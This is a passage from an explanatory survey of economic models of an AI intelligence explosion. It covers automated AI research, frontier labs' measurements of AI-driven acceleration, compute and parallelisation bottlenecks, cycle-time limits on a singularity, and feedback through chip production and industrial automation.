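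This margin is comfortable but not safe. The capability returns would be 1.35 if σ were 0, or 1.37 if instead long tasks were as common as his most pessimistic estimate implies. With both changes, the returns would be about 0.53, and the condition would clearly fail.

The larger doubt is whether task length is the right measure. The method assumes that an AI system can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. But deciding to abandon a research direction may take an experienced scientist ten minutes and still be harder to automate than a week of programming. METR's tasks also have outcomes that an evaluator can score, while much of research does not. If the hardest work to automate consists of short, ill-defined judgements, a lengthening horizon will overstate how quickly people become unnecessary.

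### The simulations

Both conditions hold on the central estimates, with efficiency returns of 1.07 and capability returns of 3.45. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew random values for six inputs 200,000 times. The capability condition held in 85 per cent of the draws, the efficiency condition in 56 per cent, and both in 49 per cent. In 37 per cent, AI learned new tasks quickly enough but efficiency grew too slowly. Only the efficiency condition held in 7 per cent, and neither held in the remaining 7 per cent.

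The 49 per cent figure is the share of draws that meet the conditions when the inputs vary over ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. Different ranges would give a different share, and more draws would not correct a mistake in the model. The model leaves out, for example, the computing power that experiments need, and it treats superhuman skill at choosing research directions as just a gain in efficiency.

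His more robust finding is that efficiency is the tighter limit, with lower returns than capability in 80 per cent of draws. This finding depends only on which returns are lower, so it would still hold if an error raised or lowered both together. One likely source of such an error is the estimate of growth in research staff, which is in the denominator of both ratios. But an error in the task-length method would affect only capability, and could change which returns are lower.

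### Weak links in the wider economy

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti reach a much calmer conclusion in *Past automation and future A.I.* (2026). They also model machines taking over tasks one after another, but they apply the model to economic growth. They find that "weak links", the essential tasks that improve slowly, keep growth moderate even as automation spreads.

Tadepalli describes the mechanics of his model as almost identical to those of such growth models, so the difference probably lies mostly in the models' scope and assumed speed of automation. If σ is 0.5 and the share of tasks that need people falls by 2 per cent a year, the ceiling set by human work rises by only about 4 per cent a year. On Tadepalli's central figures, software progress alone cuts the share of AI research that needs people by about 69 per cent a year, and the ceiling rises roughly 19-fold.

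AI research may be unusually quick to automate because, as Chan and colleagues point out, it is mainly digital, many of its results are easy to measure, and AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's. The wider economy also includes nursing, construction and court hearings. Both papers could therefore be right, with AI software improving explosively for a time while the economy as a whole responds slowly. But the argument about weak links also applies inside a laboratory. If a few research tasks prove as hard to automate as nursing, Tadepalli's rate of automation will not last.

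### The companies' own records

Anthropic has published the most direct measure of how much research AI does by itself. For *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright sorted the company's model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. According to Chan and colleagues, the share that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

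These figures allow a rough check on the task-length method. If everything else counts as work that needs people, the human-only share fell from 99 to 74 per cent in five months, a continuously compounded rate of 0.70 a year. Tadepalli's method implies 2.53 a year before removing the effect of larger training runs. Using 0.70 instead would lower the capability returns from 3.45 to just under 1. That estimate is probably too low, because AI may already be able to do some tasks that people still lead, and because a share that starts near zero may grow slowly at first. Still, these figures are the only direct record, and they are less favourable to an explosion than the task-length method.

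Automating 26 per cent of research tasks would not by itself speed research up very much. Even with unlimited AI labour, research effort could rise to at most about 2.2 times its original level when σ is 0.61, and 1.35 times when σ is 0. But in Tadepalli's model, AI contributes nothing to a task until it can do all of it. In practice, AI also helps people with the other 74 per cent, so the real gain could be larger.

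OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how much its researchers had come to use AI agents in their daily work. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computation a day on them. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

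The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed a steep rise in this spending in late July and guesses that it began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a better model led researchers to use more AI labour, which is a small example of the loop. But running time and spending are inputs, and an agent that spends eight hours on a task may achieve much less or much more than a person would.

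In the same account, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although the company's computing power had also grown.

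Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt, the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview published in late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reports.

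The two statements are compatible, since AI may be supplying part of the growing effort needed to keep progress steady. But a feedback loop is too weak to cause explosive growth if it only keeps progress steady while the company's computing power is also growing.

### Why the share of AI-written code does not measure feedback

DeepMind's report also shows that AI can write most of a company's code without an obvious effect on the pace of research. The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide even to how much code people produce. At the end of 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of Anthropic's code, the company's code output per person was about 2.5 times its old level. By the second quarter of 2026 it had more than tripled again, to eight times the old level, although AI's share had little room left to rise.

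Writing more code does not increase research output by the same proportion. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, and σ between coding and their other work is 1, eight times the code multiplies their output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

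Kwa (2026) found that this answer hardly changes for values of σ between 0.5 and 2. If coding and other work are hard to substitute for each other, AI must have made coding extremely fast to produce so much extra code, which gives researchers much more time for everything else. If they are easy to substitute, researchers may have shifted their time towards coding, so a smaller speedup explains the same output.

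The calculation also helps to estimate σ between coding and other research work. If σ were 0, researchers would want more code only in proportion to their other work, and output of code could at most double. An eightfold rise rules that out, provided that the extra code is useful. Kwa argues that σ is at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean that AI had made coding more than 23 times faster and that researchers now spent less than 17 per cent of their time on it. This is some evidence against the strongest version of the bottleneck argument, although σ between coding and other work may differ from σ between the tasks AI can do and those it cannot.

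The extra code may also be worth less than the old code. In a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote 1.83 times as many lines per task with AI, according to the central estimate. If the same held at Anthropic, the real increase in code would be 4.4-fold and the gain in researchers' output about twofold. AI also makes it easy to write programs that nobody would have bothered with before. For this reason, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in October 2025 that engineers would become less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code. Kwa allows for such effects, and his central estimate for Anthropic in mid-2026 is a gain of about 2.5-fold from coding agents.

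Surveys of researchers do not settle how much AI speeds up their work. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the staff survey in it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. People are also bad at judging such effects. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

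Estimates differ widely on how much progress speeds up when researchers become more productive. Anthropic said that doubling its overall pace would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it observed, or roughly 40-fold if it observed 4-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and puts the requirement at about 5-fold. Kwa uses a formula in which 3.5-fold is enough. The estimates differ partly over how far progress depends on computing power rather than labour.

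The strength of the feedback depends on how much research effort rises when AI improves further, and even a perfect measure of the current speed-up would not show this. Suppose AI writes all the code at two laboratories, and both have become twice as fast. At the first, the next model will also choose the experiments, which will double the pace again. At the second, the next model will only write the same code faster, and researchers will still wait for the same meetings and decisions.

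### From a faster pace to a self-sustaining acceleration

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best outside evidence about the pace of progress. A small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If so, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

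The estimate is very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop a further acceleration, but it also says that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the removed material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot check METR's finding about them.

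According to the website Globaia, METR found that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Much of the gain so far has come from making people faster at tasks they still do, which Tadepalli's model does not include.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper by Cunningham and his co-authors, examines self-sustaining acceleration, which has to continue even if the company adds no staff or computers. A doubled pace is also different from this, because a tool that doubled every researcher's output and then never improved would raise the pace only once. Anthropic has been adding both staff and computers, so its record cannot show what the self-improvement loop would do by itself.

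Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out. AI might run short of data or computing power, or its gains might be confined to particular kinds of algorithm or research skill. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and conclude they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most uncertain quantity in their model is how much a rise in AI capabilities speeds up algorithmic progress.

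Their paper therefore includes a "wish list" of facts that laboratories could publish. Companies have already released much about how their staff use AI, but that missing quantity cannot be calculated from counts of code and agents. To estimate it, a laboratory would need to compare the rate of algorithmic progress before and after its researchers got a better model, and separate the model's effect from those of new staff and computers. Kwa suggests a simpler comparison that would also help, between the share of time researchers spend on coding now and the share before they had AI. If that share has fallen sharply, the remaining work is hard to replace and σ is low. If it has stayed about the same, σ is close to 1, and the people still involved limit progress much less.

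## Computing power, waiting time and ceilings

Even if AI could do every research task, it would need computers to test its ideas, and it would have to wait for the results. It would also run out of improvements as software neared the best that any computer can run. These limits differ from duplicated work (λ) and harder ideas (β), although people often call them diminishing returns too. A laboratory may have too few computers to test its ideas even if it has a thousand promising ones and its researchers never duplicate work.

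### Computing power for experiments

Better software lets the same computers run more automated researchers, but these researchers have to share the computing power available for experiments. If their number grows a thousandfold, each has a thousandth as much. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewees raised computing power as a limit in 11 conversations. Some saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve with more hardware, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

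Researchers can partly make up for a shortage of computing power by thinking harder about which experiments to run, or by running smaller ones. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well this works. Here σ applies to labour and computing power, so its value may differ from that of the σ for tasks that AI and people do. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out the conditions under which a fully automated loop on a fixed stock of computers would accelerate without limit.

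| σ between labour and computing power | Condition for unlimited acceleration |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by labour's weight in research is above 1 |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as the technology improves |

In the bottom row, the fixed stock of computers caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth could then accelerate forever only if β were negative, in which case even a fixed staff of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

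### Opposite answers from the same companies

The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It is based on how companies respond to prices. When computing power becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace labour with it will buy much more of it per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change the mix.

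They found a σ of 2.58 when they counted raw computation, so labour and computing power replace each other easily. When they instead counted experiments close in size to a company's largest training runs, σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that no amount of extra labour can replace a missing experiment.

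A made-up example shows how the same facts can support both answers. Suppose computation becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and a company responds by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. Because 100 is 10 squared, σ is 2. But suppose the company's largest training run has also grown 100-fold. A full-size experiment now needs 100 times the computation at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much as before. The company still runs the same number of these experiments per researcher despite the price change, so σ is 0.

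The disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, the count of raw computation is the better guide. If ideas can be tested only at full size, more efficient software does not increase the number of experiments that fit on the computers. Chan and colleagues explain that this is because a gain in efficiency helps experiments and full training runs in the same proportion.

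Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had a single press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing power for research as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.893 when they calculated the price of computing power differently. They call this result qualitatively similar, but it falls below the threshold of 1 and so belongs in the bottom row of the table, although the data cannot distinguish it from 1.

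A value just below 1 would still leave room for a large acceleration. If computing power makes up a share w of research spending at the start, unlimited labour can raise research effort by at most a factor of

w^(−σ/(1−σ)).

With w at two-thirds, the ceiling is almost 30-fold when σ is 0.893, but only 1.5-fold when σ is 0.5.

A σ of zero is also hard to reconcile with the past decade. If extra researchers could achieve nothing without more full-size experiments, and each company's supply of those experiments was constant, then its research effort did not grow. Yet software kept improving at a roughly steady percentage rate, which constant effort could sustain only if ideas were not getting harder to find. Most of the gains may have come from larger training runs, as the experiments on transformers and LSTMs suggest, or from ideas developed elsewhere. If not, extra researchers and smaller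 experiments must have contributed something, so σ is above zero.

### How much weight to give computing power

Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r from published papers lie between about 1.2 and 1.9. They also considered the middle row of the table, where σ is exactly 1. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending indicates its weight in production. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing power for research, which gives computing power a weight of 59 per cent. A fuller accounting raised the weight to about 75 per cent, and they settled on two-thirds.

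Labour then has a weight of only one-third, so doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by 26 per cent instead of 100. The returns that matter for the loop are a third of r, or about 0.4 to 0.6 on their estimates. These are well below the 1 needed for progress to accelerate, which would require r to exceed 3.

Researchers' opinions suggest a smaller weight. Forethought cites interviews from *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might develop, in which AI researchers guessed that they would progress 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. If no work is duplicated, that implies a weight of about 0.22, whereas a weight of two-thirds implies 78 per cent slower progress. Using 0.22 would reduce Ho and Whitfill's estimates only to between 0.9 and 1.5. But the researchers were guessing about a tenfold cut, and an explosion could leave each AI researcher with far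 less than a tenth of the computing power a human researcher has now.

Some published values of r already include a correction of this kind, so applying another to them would count the same problem twice. Davidson and Houlden, for instance, lowered their estimate from 4 to 3 because the supply of computing power would stop growing. They kept the correction small partly because past growth in computing power had not let researchers run more full-size experiments, since the largest training runs had grown too. The need for full-size experiments makes labour a poor replacement for computing power, but it also means that past progress owed less to a growing supply of experiments.

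Most replies to the objection rely on small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do so. Some improvements to algorithms may need no experiments at all. But when σ is below 1, small experiments answer the objection only if predictions from small models keep improving. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is as informative as a full-size one, the company can run a thousand times as many, but that number stays constant while the AI workforce grows.

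In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer beat the older LSTM even in small training runs, but its advantage grew with scale. A small test would have picked the right design but greatly underestimated its value, and it would have missed any idea that helps only at large scale.

### Waiting for the loop to close

Some waiting remains even with unlimited computers, because many steps in a training run have to happen in order. According to Chan and colleagues, the longest runs can take three months or more. The equations for the simple loop leave out this delay.

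Ord instead models progress as a series of separate cycles, each with its own length and gain. He proves that a finite-time singularity requires both that the cycle lengths add up to a finite time and that the gains add up to infinity. The table applies his result to several cases, where A is the technology level.

| Length of successive cycles, in months | Gain in each cycle | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
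| 1, 1, 1, 1, ... | A doubles | No, growth is exponential |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, ... | A is squared | No, but growth is super-exponential |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... | A is multiplied by 2^A | No, but growth is faster still |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | 1 unit each time | Yes, after two months |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... units | Yes, after two months |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... units | No, the total gain stays below 2 |

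If the first cycle takes a month and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many cycles fit into two months. But if every cycle takes a month, only twelve fit into a year. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so the total gain is finite at any date, however much each cycle adds. The same holds if cycles get shorter but never drop below some minimum length, such as a day or a second.

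Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion with Jones's equation in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. In their version, an improvement immediately makes further ideas harder to find, but it adds to research effort only after a fixed delay for deployment. Any such delay, however short, removes the singularity, though growth is still super-exponential if r is above 1. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.39, the total number of times the technology has doubled eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a technology that had doubled 20 times would have doubled about 40 times half a year later, and 80 times about half a year after that.

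The minimum length of a cycle depends on what AI is improving. Ord estimates that a cycle takes decades for a new generation of chip-making machines, months for a better way to train models, and seconds for changes to the software that surrounds a model. The shortest cycles affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the slower parts improve too.

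Training runs can also get shorter. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can train the same model in half the time instead of training a better one. Forethought tested a version of its model in which training time must halve each time the pace of progress doubles. If the pace would otherwise double after every five doublings of software efficiency, it now doubles after every six, because one doubling goes into shortening training. This hardly changed the results. But the test assumes that training can keep getting shorter, so it does not show what would happen if training had a minimum length. A company can partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving a model it has already trained, although nobody knows how far that can go.

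### Limits on working in parallel

Adding researchers can also save time, and in Jones's equation it always does. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast, and adding more can raise the speed without limit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible, since even an unlimited staff would have to find, make and test several rounds of changes.

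He proposes that there is a limit to how much research effort a field can use at once. The limit rises with better ways to divide and combine work, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, or a simulator accurate enough for engineers to test many changes to a factory at the same time. Effort beyond the limit adds nothing until these methods improve.

If the limit rises as fast as research effort, the usual condition on r still decides whether growth accelerates. If the limit rises more slowly, but fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of ideas, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to keep growth exponential, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely. In Trammell's model, an r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient.

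AI systems that do research may be able to work in much larger teams than people can. New copies start with everything the original knows, so they don't need years of training, and they can share code and records of experiments. That could raise the limit a great deal when AI takes over research, but only once. However, copies tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could make the copies more varied, and a system that becomes more intelligent can get more out of each step that has to be done in sequence.

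Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises. Trammell proposes giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Researchers could see at what size extra agents stop helping, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

### An explosion without a singularity

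A minimum cycle time rules out a singularity but still allows extremely fast growth. For example, under the table's second row, a technology level that starts at 2 and is squared every month reaches a number with 1,234 digits after a year, though no real technology would grow this fast.

In a more realistic case, AI improves by 10 per cent in every cycle. If a cycle takes six months, AI doubles in about three and a half years. Suppose automation gradually shortens the cycle to one week. Growth is super-exponential while the cycles are getting shorter. Once they settle at one week, growth is exponential again, but each doubling takes just over seven weeks, and a year brings as much progress as 26 years did with six-month cycles. Ord considers it plausible that progress would follow a sequence like this and then level off near a ceiling.

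This would still be an intelligence explosion, although the acceleration stops and there is no singularity. Ord adds that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers even if the growth curve kept its shape, because a decade of progress would happen in a year. Arguments against a singularity are therefore weak evidence against an explosion unless they also show that the shortest achievable cycle is still long.

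### How much progress comes before the ceiling

Since r must fall below 1 as software nears its best possible form, the effect on an explosion depends on how far away that point is. Forethought's Davidson and Houlden simulated progress from the moment AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, while the number of computers stays fixed. They drew random values for four inputs.

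| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| r at the start, corrected for fixed computing power | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent on additional AI researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Duplicated work and limited computing power make the initial speed-up much smaller than 900-fold. With σ at 1, equal weights on labour and computing power, and λ at 0.6, having thirty times as many researchers speeds progress up 2.8-fold, and thinking thirty times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. In a survey, five AI researchers gave estimates that correspond to about 10-fold on average. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious. But if σ were 0.5, the same equal weights would limit the speed-up to twofold, even with unlimited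 labour.

Their estimate of the distance to the ceiling involves much more guesswork. They estimate that a person learns from about 10^24 calculations in a lifetime and assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes about 10^28. Matching human learning would therefore make training 10,000 times as efficient, with an uncertainty of a hundredfold in each direction. They guess that better data and learning methods could add another factor of between 10,000 and 10 billion. Since the effective computing power used in training has recently grown about tenfold a year, they count each factor of ten as one year of progress.

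In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at the median of 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of those doublings, when training is about 70 times as efficient as at the start. With median inputs, the pace of progress rises by only about 30 per cent before it begins to fall, so the initial jump contributes far more than the later acceleration.

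Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. They assume that software and computing power have recently contributed equally to progress, so software alone would need to make six years of progress to produce three years of overall progress. The table compares their results with what would happen if software progress continued at its initial speed and never reached a ceiling.

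| Progress, at recent rates | Share of simulations | Share if the initial speed continued |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years within one year | 57 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 10 years within one year | 18 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 3 years within four months | 41 per cent | 21 per cent |
| 10 years within four months | 12 per cent | 0 per cent |

Over a full year, the results are almost the same with feedback as with the assumed initial speed-up alone, because the simulations that accelerate roughly balance those that slow down or reach the ceiling. Feedback matters much more over four months, where it doubles the chance of three years of progress and accounts for all of the chance of ten years. A reader who doubts the headline figure of 60 per cent therefore has more reason to question the assumed range for the initial speed-up, 2 to 32, than the values of r.

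The simulation may overstate the explosion because weaker AI systems will have found many of the easy improvements before full automation. When Davidson and Houlden made automation gradual, the chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, at 59 per cent, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32 per cent. That chance probably rose because the gradual version uses more generous inputs. It starts earlier, with a median r of 1.7 and more room below the ceiling.

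They also assume that nobody pauses the research to check that it is safe or to understand the results, and that progress stops only near the limits of software in general. Ord lists several lower ceilings, including gaps in available training data and weaknesses in the AI system that starts the process. But the simulation could also understate progress, because it allows no new computers after AI takes over the research, an assumption that its authors call conservative.

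## Feedback through hardware and the wider economy

Models of a software intelligence explosion hold the stock of computers fixed, but AI companies buy more chips every year. AI can help engineers design better chips and can raise the output of the economy that pays for them. Each of these effects adds a feedback loop, and together the loops can make progress accelerate even if each is too weak to do so alone.

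### Two technologies that speed each other up

Davidson and colleagues begin with two technologies, software and chips. Each has its own difficulty exponent, β, and each benefits from a spillover, the percentage by which its progress speeds up when the other technology improves by 1 per cent. Growth explodes if

spillover to software × spillover to chips > β of software × β of chips.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that β is 0.8 for software and 0.2 for chips, while the spillovers are 0.6 to software and 0.4 to chips. If chips stopped improving, software progress would slow, because each doubling would cut its percentage growth rate to 57 per cent of what it was. Chip progress would slow too if software stopped improving.

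If chips improve by 10 per cent a year, they sustain software growth of 7.5 per cent, because 0.6 divided by 0.8 is 0.75. That in turn sustains 15 per cent growth in chips, because 0.4 divided by 0.2 is 2. Another round raises software growth to 11.25 per cent and chip growth to 22.5 per cent. Each round multiplies both growth rates by 1.5, which is the product of the spillovers (0.24) divided by the product of the difficulties (0.16). If β for chips were 0.4 instead of 0.2, each round would multiply them by 0.75 and growth would slow.

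A strong link can therefore make up for a weak one, whereas research in Tadepalli's model needed fast progress in both efficiency and capability. But if better software did nothing for chip design, the product of the spillovers would be zero, however strong the other link was.

Better hardware may add a lot to software progress. The experiments on transformers and LSTMs suggest that many software improvements have their full effect only in bigger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until the company has enough computing power to use them. In that case, new chips would allow gains that a software-only loop could not reach.

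### The condition for the whole economy

The full model adds investment. Output pays for computers, the computers run AI workers, and the AI workers either produce goods or do research. The amount of AI labour depends on how much hardware the economy buys, how good the chips are and how efficient the software is. If f is the share of a sector's tasks that AI does, growth is explosive when

f(goods) + f(general research)/β + f(software research)/β + f(hardware research)/β > 1,

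where each research sector has its own β.

To see where the terms come from, suppose AI labour grows by 1 per cent and AI does 20 per cent of the tasks in every sector. Total labour in each sector then grows by 0.2 per cent. Goods output eventually rises by 0.2 per cent too, and the economy spends some of the increase on more computers. The extra research labour eventually raises the technology level by 0.2/β per cent. (With no duplicated work, dividing by β is the same as multiplying by r.) The sum of these two percentages is how much AI labour grows in response to the original 1 per cent. If it is above 1, each round of feedback is larger than the last.

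The next table uses difficulty exponents from the historical records of research productivity.

| Sector | β | Contribution to the sum if AI does every task |
|---|---|---|
| Production of goods and services | – | 1 |
| General research | about 2 | about 0.5 |
| Software research | about 1 | about 1 |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 5 |

The β for general research is lower than the economy-wide 3.1 because better technology also leads to more investment in ordinary capital, which raises output by about half as much again.

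A sum of 1 is the threshold between slowing and accelerating growth. If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the sum is 7.5 times that share, so it reaches 1 when AI does 13 per cent of tasks. If AI works only in software and hardware research, it has to do 17 per cent of the tasks in each. If it works only in hardware research, it has to do 20 per cent, and if it works only in software research, it has to do all the tasks.

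Growth rises steeply as automation approaches the threshold. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, automating 8 per cent of tasks is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate.

Hardware research supplies two-thirds of the total, so the low thresholds depend heavily on its β, which comes from transistor counts. If a chip's usefulness rose only with the square root of its density, hardware research's contribution would fall from 5 to 2.5. The threshold would then be 20 per cent for automation everywhere and 40 per cent for automation of hardware research alone. These are still modest shares, so the result would hold even with a fairly large error in β.

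### A singularity within six years

In their best-known simulation, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in every other sector. Software research contributes 1 to the sum, and the other sectors together add about 0.32, most of it from hardware research. When the model is calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, these assumptions produce a singularity within six years.

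The extra 0.32 matters most if software research has lower returns than they assume. With 5 per cent automation elsewhere, r could fall to about 0.68 before growth stopped accelerating. The estimate of 0.83 from computer chess, for example, is too low for a software intelligence explosion but high enough for growth to accelerate with that automation.

Davidson and colleagues warn, however, that if the sum is only slightly above 1, growth may take many decades to become explosive. They also call the six-year result an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it leaves out bottlenecks.

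### Machines that build more workers

Goods production appears in the condition, although it yields no discoveries, because replacing people with machines creates feedback that human labour does not. Higher output lets an economy build more machines, but it no longer leads to more people. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that building many more factories today would be useless because no workers would be available to staff them. Rich economies therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces worn-out equipment. If machines could do the work, an economy could produce its own workforce and reinvest much more.

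Trammell and Korinek analyse the simplest case, where machines can do everything people do. If each machine can build a fixed number of new machines a year, output grows exponentially without any new ideas. If research keeps raising that number, the machines might double in the first year and triple in the second, so growth is super-exponential. The sum for the whole economy gives the same dividing line between exponential and super-exponential growth, since full automation of goods production contributes exactly 1. Full automation of general research contributes about half that, which fits their conclusion that automating research may not transform growth by itself.

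Binder estimated how fast such an economy could copy itself, using government tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another. With existing production methods and no research, output would double about once a year. Robots would add little to the cost. A robot that cost $30,000 and replaced labour worth $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work.

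*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a more technical account of the calculation, adds the obstacles one at a time. The figures below assume that factories run around the clock except for realistic downtime.

| Obstacles included | Output doubles every |
|---|---|
| None (labour is free and people consume nothing) | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fuel that need twice as much capital | 1.0 years |
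| Delivery and construction delays | 1.2 years |
| Consumption by people | 2.2 years |

Even the growth in the bottom row is extremely fast by historical standards, but it is steady and exponential. The economy's growth rate would rise from its present level to the new one, then stop rising unless technology also improved.

Limited natural resources weaken this loop slightly. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which land and other fixed resources account for 5 per cent of production. Full automation of goods production then contributes 0.95 instead of 1, so growth can't continue without better technology. But each 1 per cent of technological progress a year would sustain 20 per cent economic growth, whereas today it sustains about 1.5 per cent. If AI also did the research, it would not have to add much to bring the sum back above 1.

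### When some tasks hold up the rest

The 13 per cent threshold assumes that a shortage of human work on the other 87 per cent of tasks never limits total output, because Davidson and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, to exactly 1. If σ is 0.5 and AI does 13 per cent of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can raise a sector's effective labour by at most 32 per cent. This one-time gain would not lead to an explosion.

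They accept Jones and Tonetti's argument that such bottlenecks, or weak links, are important, but show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The ceiling gives an idea of the speed needed. Once human work is the bottleneck, the share of tasks that need people must shrink at (1−σ) times the growth rate of effective labour. If σ is 0.5, that share has to fall by 29 per cent a year for effective labour to double every year, and by 50 per cent a year for it to double every six months.

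Explosive growth keeps speeding up, so the pace of automation would have to keep rising too. An economy that reached 13 per cent automation and stayed there would not grow explosively. The low threshold is therefore much less alarming than it first appears, because explosive growth depends on how quickly AI learns the remaining tasks.

Binder is less worried about bottlenecks, because workers freed from other jobs could move to the tasks that machines cannot do. If people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. He expects AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks by then. The 20-fold figure is the ceiling for σ = 0, so the estimate is conservative, but the forecast about the remaining tasks is a guess.

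### Why the hardware route is slower

A company can install new software on all its computers in a day, but it cannot build a chip factory or a power plant that quickly. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats as close to the best current practice, while most factories take one to two years. Even once AI can do all cognitive work, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. A feedback loop that runs through new factories and power plants could complete only a few cycles in those six years.

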